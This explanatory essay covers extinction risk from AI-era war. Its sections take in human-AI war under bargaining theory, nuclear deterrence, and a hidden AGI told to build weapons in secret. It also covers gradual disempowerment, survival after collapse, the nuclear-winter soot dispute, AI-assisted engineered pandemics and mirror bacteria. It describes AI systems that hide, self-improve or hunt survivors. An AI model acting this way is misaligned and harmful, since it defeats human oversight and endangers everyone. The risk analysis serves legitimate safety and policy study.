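For a war to cause extinction, it must start and then escalate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals and roughly human-level power. He expects each side to misjudge the other's strength, and humans to fear a rapid growth in AI capabilities that no promise could offset. He also explains why both sides might struggle to limit the fighting once it began.

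He models the decision as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4 of what is at stake, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Enemies usually get that confidence from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, limits so obvious that each side expects the other to recognize them. Coastlines, borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons have served this purpose. AI systems might have no territory or civilians they want to protect, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving them a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, partly so that a war could stop at its border.

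His argument applies less well to a war between human governments that use AI, because each side would still have cities to lose. But some of the same uncertainty would remain. A government whose power grid and satellites failed in the same hour might not know whether the attack was a warning or the start of a nuclear strike. Goldstein notes that people make more errors when they must decide faster.

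### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

In the ten-year example, the rival attacked because it would lose only 200 points in a war. If each side would lose more than 400 points, the rival would do better to take the first year's 100 points and lose the race. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause losses that large, which is the simplest reason to think that AI powers would not fight each other directly.

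Deterrence works only if a country can still strike back after an attack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about the AI race, claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025) are less certain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. Many American weapons are on submarines hidden deep underwater, and seawater limits what even a brilliant AI could detect. The weapons run on old technology and have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly, though an attacker might interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Governments that saw the danger coming could also protect their arsenals better, for instance by letting more people order a launch.

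If deterrence holds, a country that loses the AI race does not have to surrender. Goldstein and Salib expect it could still defend its own territory but would lose influence abroad, because nuclear threats are not credible in smaller conflicts. America's nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A diffuse world might therefore have many more wars between lesser or allied states without an all-out nuclear war.

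Frightened governments might go further and build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. Fearon notes that a declining state would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in. A dead hand would make that commitment, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely. Goldstein and Salib add that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off its own hidden stockpile in a remote place. Deterrence of this kind prevents wars by making any war that does happen harder to survive, so it fits poorly with a plan that relies on survivors.

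### An attack that nobody sees coming

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) discusses whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. Nuclear deterrence offers little protection against the second danger, because a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it cannot find.

The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Its argument has four steps:

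1. Developers learn to build AGI that reliably follows its owners' orders.
2. The first owners do not use it to stop everyone else, perhaps because the attempt could start a nuclear war, and so AGI spreads.
3. Any owner can then order an AGI to hide, build automated factories, perhaps underground or away from Earth, and improve itself until it has a weapon that will work.
4. The first owner to do this probably wins, so those who hope for peace are at the mercy of the most ruthless.

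The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. Many real rivals cooperate because they will meet again and can punish cheating. Fearon explains that this fails between two gunslingers who could each shoot the other in the back, because a dead victim cannot punish anyone.

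The risk of such an attack rises with the number of owners. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ordering one in any year, nine owners would face about a 9 per cent chance of at least one attempt in a year, and a hundred would face about 63 per cent. The essay concedes that a handful of governments might survive for some time, as the nine nuclear powers have, but doubts that they could do so indefinitely. It predicts either extinction or a permanent dystopia under the winner, the kind of dictatorship that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

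Its proposed solution also concentrates power. The proposal relies on the first groups that control AGI to declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their own AGI, and share the benefits widely enough that other governments agree. People who fear lock-in would want to know who could remove those groups if they broke their word.

The argument depends heavily on its third step. A secret project would have to outgrow the combined efforts of everyone who was not hiding, and its factories would need energy, materials and time, any of which could reveal them. The essay accepts that there are good arguments against the outcome being inevitable. A world with many AGI owners could still be very dangerous if a small project could produce a decisive weapon, since that would require much less growth than conquering the world with factories.

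### Whether other powers could stop an attacker

Spreading AI creates more possible attackers, but also more parties that might detect or defeat an attack. Suppose each power has a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a year, and each of the others has an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping the attack. With two powers, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 1.4 per cent. With nine, it falls to about 0.5 per cent. But if each power has only a 1 per cent chance of stopping an attack, the risk rises from about 2 per cent with two powers to about 8 per cent with nine. Adding a tenth power lowers the risk only if each has more than a 10 per cent chance of stopping an attack.

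Spreading advanced AI among many powers therefore protects much better against a visible army, which many neighbours can help to resist, than against a pathogen or a hidden AI project. It could make matters worse if the means of defence do not spread too.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tried to dominate AI alone would expect rivals to sabotage its projects. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess this proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The threat might restrain the leader, but carrying it out could mean attacking data centres, which might start a preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

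Defenders could also try to develop protection faster. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first or soon afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Even imperfect protection can help, because it lowers the reward for striking first. But Bostrom warns that protection is not a lasting solution if destruction remains easier than defence however far technology advances.

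Fear of a common disaster may also encourage rivals to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that the risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A government that expects to lose everything if terrorists get AI has some reason to help a rival keep it from them.

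### Losing control without a war

Competition could also end human control in peacetime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and states have always needed people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies have to make things that people want. Governments need people to pay taxes, and they need soldiers and officials who will obey.

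If AI does this work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that does not, and a state that insists on human commanders may fall behind its rivals. A takeover could happen this way without anyone planning it. Bostrom calls this a Type 2b vulnerability, in which many people each have good reason to take a small step towards a result that none of them wants.

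At first people might grow richer while their influence shrank. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, until some could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't depend on taxing them. They think the process could become irreversible and might even lead to extinction. If so, there would be no war or collapse after which survivors could choose a different course.

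The paper describes a mechanism and does not estimate how likely it is. People could keep a share of the new wealth by owning companies or taxing them, and societies that noticed the danger could require human control over important decisions. That requirement might slow growth, but strong defences would make slower growth safer to accept. Commercial pressure would remain, however, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to resist it could leave citizens dependent on rulers who no longer need them, because people who live on government payments instead of their own earnings have less power over the government.

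## Whether anyone would survive war, famine and infrastructure collapse

A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would still leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Humanity would go extinct only if they died too, either from the weapons or later from hunger, cold, disease or further fighting.

In a 2020 post on the EA Forum, Luisa Rodriguez tried to judge how likely those later deaths are. She supposed that a catastrophe had already killed a given share of the world's people, and that nearly all the systems supplying food, water, power, transport, communications and government had then failed everywhere for more than six months. She asked whether everyone else would die within about a generation. She did not estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and she excluded any second catastrophe that might follow.

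### Three cases of collapse

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Assumed damage | Example | Verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | A pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | A nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

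If half the world's population died but equipment was undamaged, Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, because the four billion survivors could probably keep some regions running. If it did collapse, she expects violent competition for food to leave between 10 and 100 million people alive. One commenter on her post thinks this is far too gloomy, because food and energy together make up about 15 per cent of the world economy, much of that goes on luxuries such as meat, and half the population could work the better half of the farmland. Another replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, which would stop essential industries.

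In the 90 per cent case, she expects hundreds of millions more to die in famine and fighting, leaving between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of survivors. "Very unlikely" means a chance of 1 to 10 per cent. A commenter thought that chance was too high, because 800 million is about the world's population in 1750 and farmers now grow several times as much food on the same land. But much of that gain depends on fertilizer and pesticides, and modern crop varieties might do worse than traditional ones without them.

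If 99.99 per cent of people died, droughts, storms and disease would probably reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if the catastrophe harms neither infrastructure nor climate. The initial 800,000 is only ten times the upper end of that range.

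These conclusions are informed guesses, and Rodriguez calls the work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern systems, two or three on farming in a nuclear winter, and one or two on conflict.

### Leftover supplies and the skills to replace them

After a collapse, shops, warehouses, pharmacies and fuel tanks would still hold goods. Rodriguez calls the time these would last the "grace period". Its length depends mostly on how many people share the goods, so survivors would have longer to learn if more people had died. Billions of people would use the goods up in several months to a year, while hundreds of millions might live on them for a decade. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, so spoilage would be the real limit.

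Some of her assumptions are generous. She estimates that a nuclear war would destroy 55 per cent of supplies, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed countries or their allies. She also expects petrol to stay usable for five years, while a commenter says three to six months. Another commenter points out that the world's food stocks vary with the season, from about six months' supply at the end of the year to perhaps only three just before the northern harvest.

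During the grace period, survivors would have to learn to farm, fish and find clean water. People have failed at this before. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. The explorers Burke and Wills died in Australia after eating nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless it is prepared the way local people knew.

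Survivors of a modern collapse would be better equipped than those explorers, with knives, lighters, plastic bottles and libraries. When Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge the explorers had lacked, she found almost all of it. A better reason for confidence is that one to two billion people probably live by subsistence farming. She expects that after a pandemic that killed half of humanity, more than 50 million of these farmers would still have the land, skills and materials to feed themselves. In a normal climate, traditional farming could support as many as three billion people, and the most primitive hunting and gathering could support about ten million.

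### How few people are enough

The minimum viable population is the smallest group that can keep reproducing without dying out. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some inherited diseases.

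Those examples are mainly evidence about genetic variety. A group must also survive droughts, epidemics and bad luck. A village of 300 could have enough genetic variety and still starve after two bad harvests. A commenter notes that biologists usually include such dangers when they calculate the minimum viable population.

Survivors might also be too scattered to form groups large enough to last. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, there would be 80,000 bands, each too small to last alone. Rodriguez calculates that a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, while a group of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She ignores mountains and seas, and assumes that people want to meet. Fear of infection or attack could keep them apart for years, but she thinks it very unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid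 each other for a generation.

### The chance that every group dies out

Rodriguez is fairly optimistic because humanity survives if even one viable group does. Suppose a catastrophe kills 99.9 per cent of people and leaves 8 million, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000.

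| How 8 million survivors live | Chance that all groups die out, at 99% each |
|---|---|
| 8,000 groups of 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 800 groups of 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

The chance of extinction in this table is higher for larger groups only because there are fewer of them and each group is assumed to have the same 99 per cent chance of dying out, whatever its size. A society of a million is much harder to wipe out than a village. Even in the 99.99 per cent case, Rodriguez would put the chance of losing any one group of 100,000 at no more than 80 per cent. With eight groups, the chance of extinction would then be at most 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17 per cent.

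The weak point is the assumption that each group's fate is independent. If a single cause has a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, and the 800 groups otherwise succeed or fail separately, the chance of extinction is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003, or just over 5 per cent. Dividing the survivors into more groups cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

A shared cause can raise the risk of extinction even if it is not certain to kill everyone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions become so bad everywhere that each group has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. Under those conditions, the probability that all 800 groups die out is about 92 per cent, so the overall risk is about 9 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that such links between groups would make her figures too low. The risk therefore depends mostly on whether anything could threaten all the survivors at once, as a nuclear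 winter might.

### How cold and hungry a nuclear winter would be

Soot from burning cities can dim the sun for years only if the heat of the fires lifts it into the stratosphere, because rain soon removes it from the lower atmosphere. Smoke from recent forest fires in Canada and Australia did rise that high. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and simulations of even a small regional war usually start with 5 million tonnes.

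Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, describe simulations in which Lili Xia, Alan Robock and others combined models of climate, crops, fisheries and livestock. Three of the wars they simulated show the range:

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
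| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 47 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 | 150 | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column is for a world of 6.7 billion people, because the researchers used figures from 2010. They assumed that international trade in food stops, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to humans. They also assumed that each country then shares out its food to keep as many people alive as possible.

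After the largest war, the air over farmland would cool by as much as 15 °C. Eos, a science magazine, reports that sunlight at the surface would fall by around 75 per cent and rainfall by about 58 per cent. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State modelled maize separately and found that harvests would fall by 7 per cent after a regional war and 80 per cent after a global one, according to PreventionWeb. ScienceBlog reports that yields would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Rodriguez allows for a decade at most, which is shorter than the slowest of these recoveries.

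Robock and colleagues estimate that a war today between the United States and Russia would kill about 6 billion people through famine, roughly three quarters of humanity, even if nobody wasted any food. That would still leave more than twice as many people alive as the 800 million survivors in the 90 per cent case.

More people would probably die after the period the estimate covers, because harvests are at their worst in the third and fourth years. The estimate also leaves out damage to transport, fertilizer and seed supplies, the breakdown of public order, radioactive fallout, and the extra ultraviolet light that would pass through a damaged ozone layer. But it also omits hardier crops and emergency foods, which could save many people.

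### The dispute over soot

How many people would starve after a nuclear war depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists disagree about. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of two groups, one from universities and a civilian research centre and the other from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons. They disagree about where the soot comes from and what kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

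*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), by the Los Alamos group, simulates a war in which India and Pakistan use 50 weapons each. When the group placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, its model cooled the world about as much as earlier studies had. When it also simulated the fires, they produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, the vast majority of which stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. Both groups' climate models respond similarly to the same soot, so their main disagreement is about how the fires behave.

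Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and had stopped the simulation too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the team tested a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the length of the simulation, but agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. It also conceded that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, in which many fires merge and drive a powerful column of hot air upwards, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. An opposing comment on Rodriguez's post argues that Hiroshima caught fire at many points at once, whereas Los Alamos simulated a single advancing line of flame, which burns much less intensely.

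Other teams have found effects that last for years, though not as long as the earliest studies suggested. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled individual smoke plumes and found climate effects lasting about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which the effects last about six years. In that simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of around 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States.

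Politics makes the dispute harder to judge. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s university and civilian government scientists have generally warned of severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have doubted it. He suggests that the laboratories have an interest in a strategy that keeps a first strike credible, but accepts that their criticisms may be sound. Robock and his co-authors support nuclear disarmament, so they are not neutral either. Better experiments on how modern cities burn would be more useful than further argument about motives.

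A committee of the US National Academies left the question open in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It ran no models of its own and did not study fallout. It found that the most uncertain steps from explosion to famine are the fires and their smoke, and how people would respond. It judged that states would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot. A United Nations panel will publish its own study in 2027.

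Whether Robock or the Los Alamos team is right matters much more for the number of deaths than for the risk of extinction. If the Los Alamos team is right, a regional war would cause far less hunger than Robock expects. Billions could starve if Robock is right, but the 90 per cent case already allows for losses on that scale. The Los Alamos team simulated only a regional war, so its result gives little reassurance about a war between the largest nuclear powers.

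### Island refuges and emergency food

Some countries would suffer much less than others. In the simulation of the largest war, Australia can still feed its people, mainly because it grows a lot of wheat, which the cooler weather harms little. New Zealand also does better than most. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, compared island countries as refuges from a long loss of sunlight and judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most promising. Australia produces far more food than it needs, but its military ties with the United States could make it a target. New Zealand is less likely to be attacked but depends on imported fuel.

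Fallout would reach these countries, though probably not in lethal amounts everywhere. In the University of Exeter simulation, about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material settles in the Southern Hemisphere. Rodriguez uses a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land area lethal to adults. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so she reduces the figure to 7.5 per cent. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian reactors might also melt down if nobody tended them. But the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, most of it not lethally, while Australia covers nearly 3 million square miles and has one reactor.

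Hungry people from Asia would also try to reach refuges like Australia and New Zealand, and might overwhelm them. And if nearly all the survivors ended up in one region, a single epidemic or attack could threaten everyone again. Rodriguez thinks this is one of the more plausible ways for a collapse to end in extinction, though she doubts that survivors would be so concentrated.

Emergency foods would give people elsewhere a better chance. Mushrooms need little light, seaweed can grow in cool water, and factories can make sugar from plant fibre or protein from microbes that feed on methane or hydrogen. These methods could save many lives if the equipment was already running when the war began. Building it afterwards would require steel, power and skilled workers when all three were scarce.

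Cold-tolerant crops need less equipment. A commenter on Rodriguez's post reports that ALLFED, an organization that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, has found several that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter. But farmers mostly plant them far from the tropics, so someone would have to transport the seed after ordinary trade had stopped. Shi's team recommends preparing kits of suitable seed in advance. The benefit may be modest, since ScienceBlog reports that adapted maize would raise production by about 10 per cent over no adaptation. David Denkenberger, ALLFED's director, told Rodriguez that he did not expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even after a fairly extreme loss of sunlight.

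### Long and wide power failures

A war fought partly with cyberattacks and drones might cut off electricity without burning cities. Some power systems would fail within 4 to 24 hours if their staff left, according to Rodriguez, although a robust hydroelectric plant such as the Hoover Dam might in theory run for years.

The blackouts on record have been either very wide or very long, but not both. In July 2012 a grid failure in India affected a region of more than 600 million people, but operators restored most of the supply within a day. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some homes had no grid power for about 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths by the following February, or about one per thousand people on the island. The storm itself caused some of those deaths. However, Puerto Rico also received food, fuel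 and repair crews from the rest of the United States, and a continent that lost power for a year during a war might get no such help.

Links between power systems can help with small failures but make large ones worse. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which participants ran imaginary companies that each supplied ten cities. Some companies could move surplus power between cities, and all chose how much spare capacity to keep. Those that could move power were 35 times as likely as the others to fail in all ten cities at once. Repairs would also be slow, since manufacturers build large transformers to order and can take more than a year to deliver one, even in peacetime.

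A year without power could kill a very large share of people in rich countries. It would do less direct harm to subsistence farmers, many of whom use little electricity, so a blackout alone is unlikely to kill everyone. It could still make extinction more likely by disabling hospitals, seed stores and emergency food factories just when survivors needed them.

### If the fighting continues after the collapse

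Rodriguez excludes a second catastrophe from her analysis, yet she discusses weapons of mass destruction in the 90 per cent case. A commenter therefore asked whether her conclusions assume that nobody uses such weapons after the collapse. The commenter roughly agreed with her if they do, but was much less certain if they are also meant to cover further attacks.

She thinks people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to launch a nuclear or biological attack. Even if they managed it, the survivors would live too far apart for one attack to kill them all. She also expects fighting to subside once there is enough food for everyone.

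The commenter doubted all of this except that the last survivors would be safe in ordinary warfare. People who had lost most of their families might fight for revenge or power even when they had enough to eat. Groups might also regain access to weapons before anyone had restored laws, treaties or a chain of command. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one because more of the weapons would still work.

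Advanced AI makes this objection more serious. Scattered survivors are fairly safe from nuclear missiles because nobody would spend one on a band of ten people, but a cheap drone that can search for people by itself could be worth using against a group that small. If automated factories kept making such drones, and the drones kept following their last orders, the attack could continue after the society that began it had collapsed. One commenter on Rodriguez's post expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals of millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon, and billions of drones that hunt down survivors even in bunkers.

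No country has such an arsenal today. Existing arsenals hold roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, and a war fought with them would very probably leave enough people to continue the species, even if it caused a severe nuclear winter. Simulations of soot and harvests model a war that ends within a week, after which survivors face only cold and hunger, so they cannot show whether the same is true of a war fought with advanced AI. In such a war, an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could also reach survivors in the refuges.

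## Whether engineered pandemics and hostile AI could kill the survivors

A nuclear winter could starve most of the Northern Hemisphere and still spare much of Australia. Distance gives less protection against a disease, which travelers can carry, or against a hostile AI that can send machines after people. The low estimates of extinction risk for scattered survivors depend on each group's survival being independent of the others', and either threat could kill many groups at once.

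Reaching every group is still hard. Suppose 100 isolated communities survive a war and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker reaches all of them about once in 38,000 attempts. To have an even chance of reaching all 100, it would need a 99.3 per cent chance of reaching each one. A weapon that keeps working can threaten the species more than a deadlier one that strikes once. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance each year of finding any community it had so far missed, it would have a 91 per cent chance of finding all 100 within ten years.

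### What limits an engineered pathogen

To end humanity on its own, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill nearly everyone it infected. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Diseases from Europe may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas, whose descendants still number in the millions. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organization RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen with 99.99 per cent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

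Isolation is the main reason a very lethal disease might not kill everyone. Once people see their neighbours dying, they close roads and harbours. A disease that spread before anyone felt ill would weaken this defence, because people would isolate too late.

Natural resistance would protect far fewer people if several diseases spread at once. If three diseases reached everyone and each independently killed 90 per cent, only 0.1 per cent of people, or 8 million, would survive all three. Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help to spread it rapidly around the world. But an island that turns away a ship avoids every disease on board. If 1 per cent of humanity lived where no infection arrived, 80 million people would survive however many pathogens an attacker released.

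The team saw these isolated communities as the attacker's main obstacle, which war could help to overcome. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the team as saying that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Refugees could carry infection into places that would otherwise have escaped it, and few communities could stay closed for decades without needing medicine or spare parts from outside.

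### AI help for attackers and defenders

AI models know a great deal about laboratory work. On the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025, which covers practical troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. But answering questions is easier than handling living material. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences were too small to rule out chance.

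The trial is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much more capable models of late 2026. In August 2026, RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk from such capabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts how likely a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in a given year. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Tests then showed that it already could. Over ten years, those yearly rates amount to about a 3 per cent and a 14 per cent chance. The experts also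 thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower the yearly figure to about 0.4 per cent. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a more explicit way to estimate the risk, based on past attacks and expert judgement, but acknowledges that experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers. Extinction would kill about 80,000 times as many people as the survey's threshold of 100,000.

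Boaz Barak expects AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, but he writes in Windows on Theory that he is less sure about the balance in biology. Attackers must obtain materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution without anyone noticing. But he thinks biological weapons may depend more on information than other weapons of mass destruction do, because many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. Since open models keep improving, he sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for stronger defences.

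Those defences work at different stages:

- Screening DNA orders can stop an attack before it begins, provided that attackers cannot simply turn to a supplier that does not screen.
- Early detection lets people isolate sooner. If infections double every five days, a warning that comes thirty days earlier arrives when there are 64 times fewer of them.
- Protective equipment works even before anyone has identified the pathogen. If each patient would infect three others, and masks and distancing prevent 70 per cent of those infections, each infects 0.9 on average and the outbreak shrinks.

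*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND exercise about a virus made with AI help, and likewise proposes better biological surveillance and early warning. But after a collapse, few companies would be left to screen orders and few factories to make vaccines. Masks already in storage would still work. Most attackers would also have lost their laboratories, so the worst case is a war that leaves one hostile power with working laboratories and everyone else without defences.

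### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. In all known life, DNA normally twists to the right and proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one unless life started again from nothing. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could pose an unprecedented danger, and urged researchers not to create them.

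Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain the danger of mirror bacteria as a balance between births and deaths. Mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly, because they could use few of the sugars around them and would depend largely on nutrients that have no handedness. But they would also die more slowly, because viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror cells, and microscopic predators would struggle to find or digest them. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond grow by 100 per cent a day and lose just as many to viruses and predators, so their number stays the same. Mirror bacteria that grew at a fifth of that rate but suffered only a tenth of the losses would increase by 10 per cent a day.

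The same could happen inside a human body. The immune system mostly recognizes bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and reversed molecules would have the wrong shapes. Cooper and Sweere compare this with inherited disorders that disable part of the immune system, two of which kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more of the body's defences than either of those two disorders disables. The bacteria could kill by multiplying, even if they produced no toxin.

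Isolation would offer much less protection against mirror bacteria than against an ordinary epidemic. Animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry the bacteria to remote islands, where they might infect crops and livestock as well as people. Once established in soil or water, they would be almost impossible to remove. Researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while an ordinary strand lasted a day. The experiment is evidence that natural enzymes would be slow to break down a mirror cell, but not that the cell could withstand drying, heat and cold.

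Some biologists doubt that mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, told Scientific American that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Uzoigwe (2025), in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, argues that ordinary bacteria would outcompete them and that hosts would keep some effective defences. He is more worried about organisms that combine normal and mirror-image molecules. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some natural bacteria already contain mirror-image amino acids and that the body can make antibodies against them, but adds that it would be unwise to rely on this partial response.

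The disagreement is about whether scarce food would hinder mirror bacteria more than a lack of natural enemies would help them. Testing this directly would require creating the organism, but Cooper and Sweere recommend indirect tests, such as growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to see how poorly they do. Sweere and Ellington both have some stake in the answer, because Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns on the danger, and restrictions could hurt Ellington's field.

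Treatment is uncertain too. Cooper and Sweere expect a few existing antibiotics to work, but antibiotics normally need help from the immune system to clear an infection. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* gives evidence that some drugs would bind less well to mirror bacteria. Protecting farmland and forests would be far harder than treating patients.

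Most experts put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). But the geneticist George Church said, in an interview quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. AI could shorten the wait by speeding up research, but that research would have to solve problems that biologists have not solved even for ordinary life, such as assembling a working cell from non-living parts.

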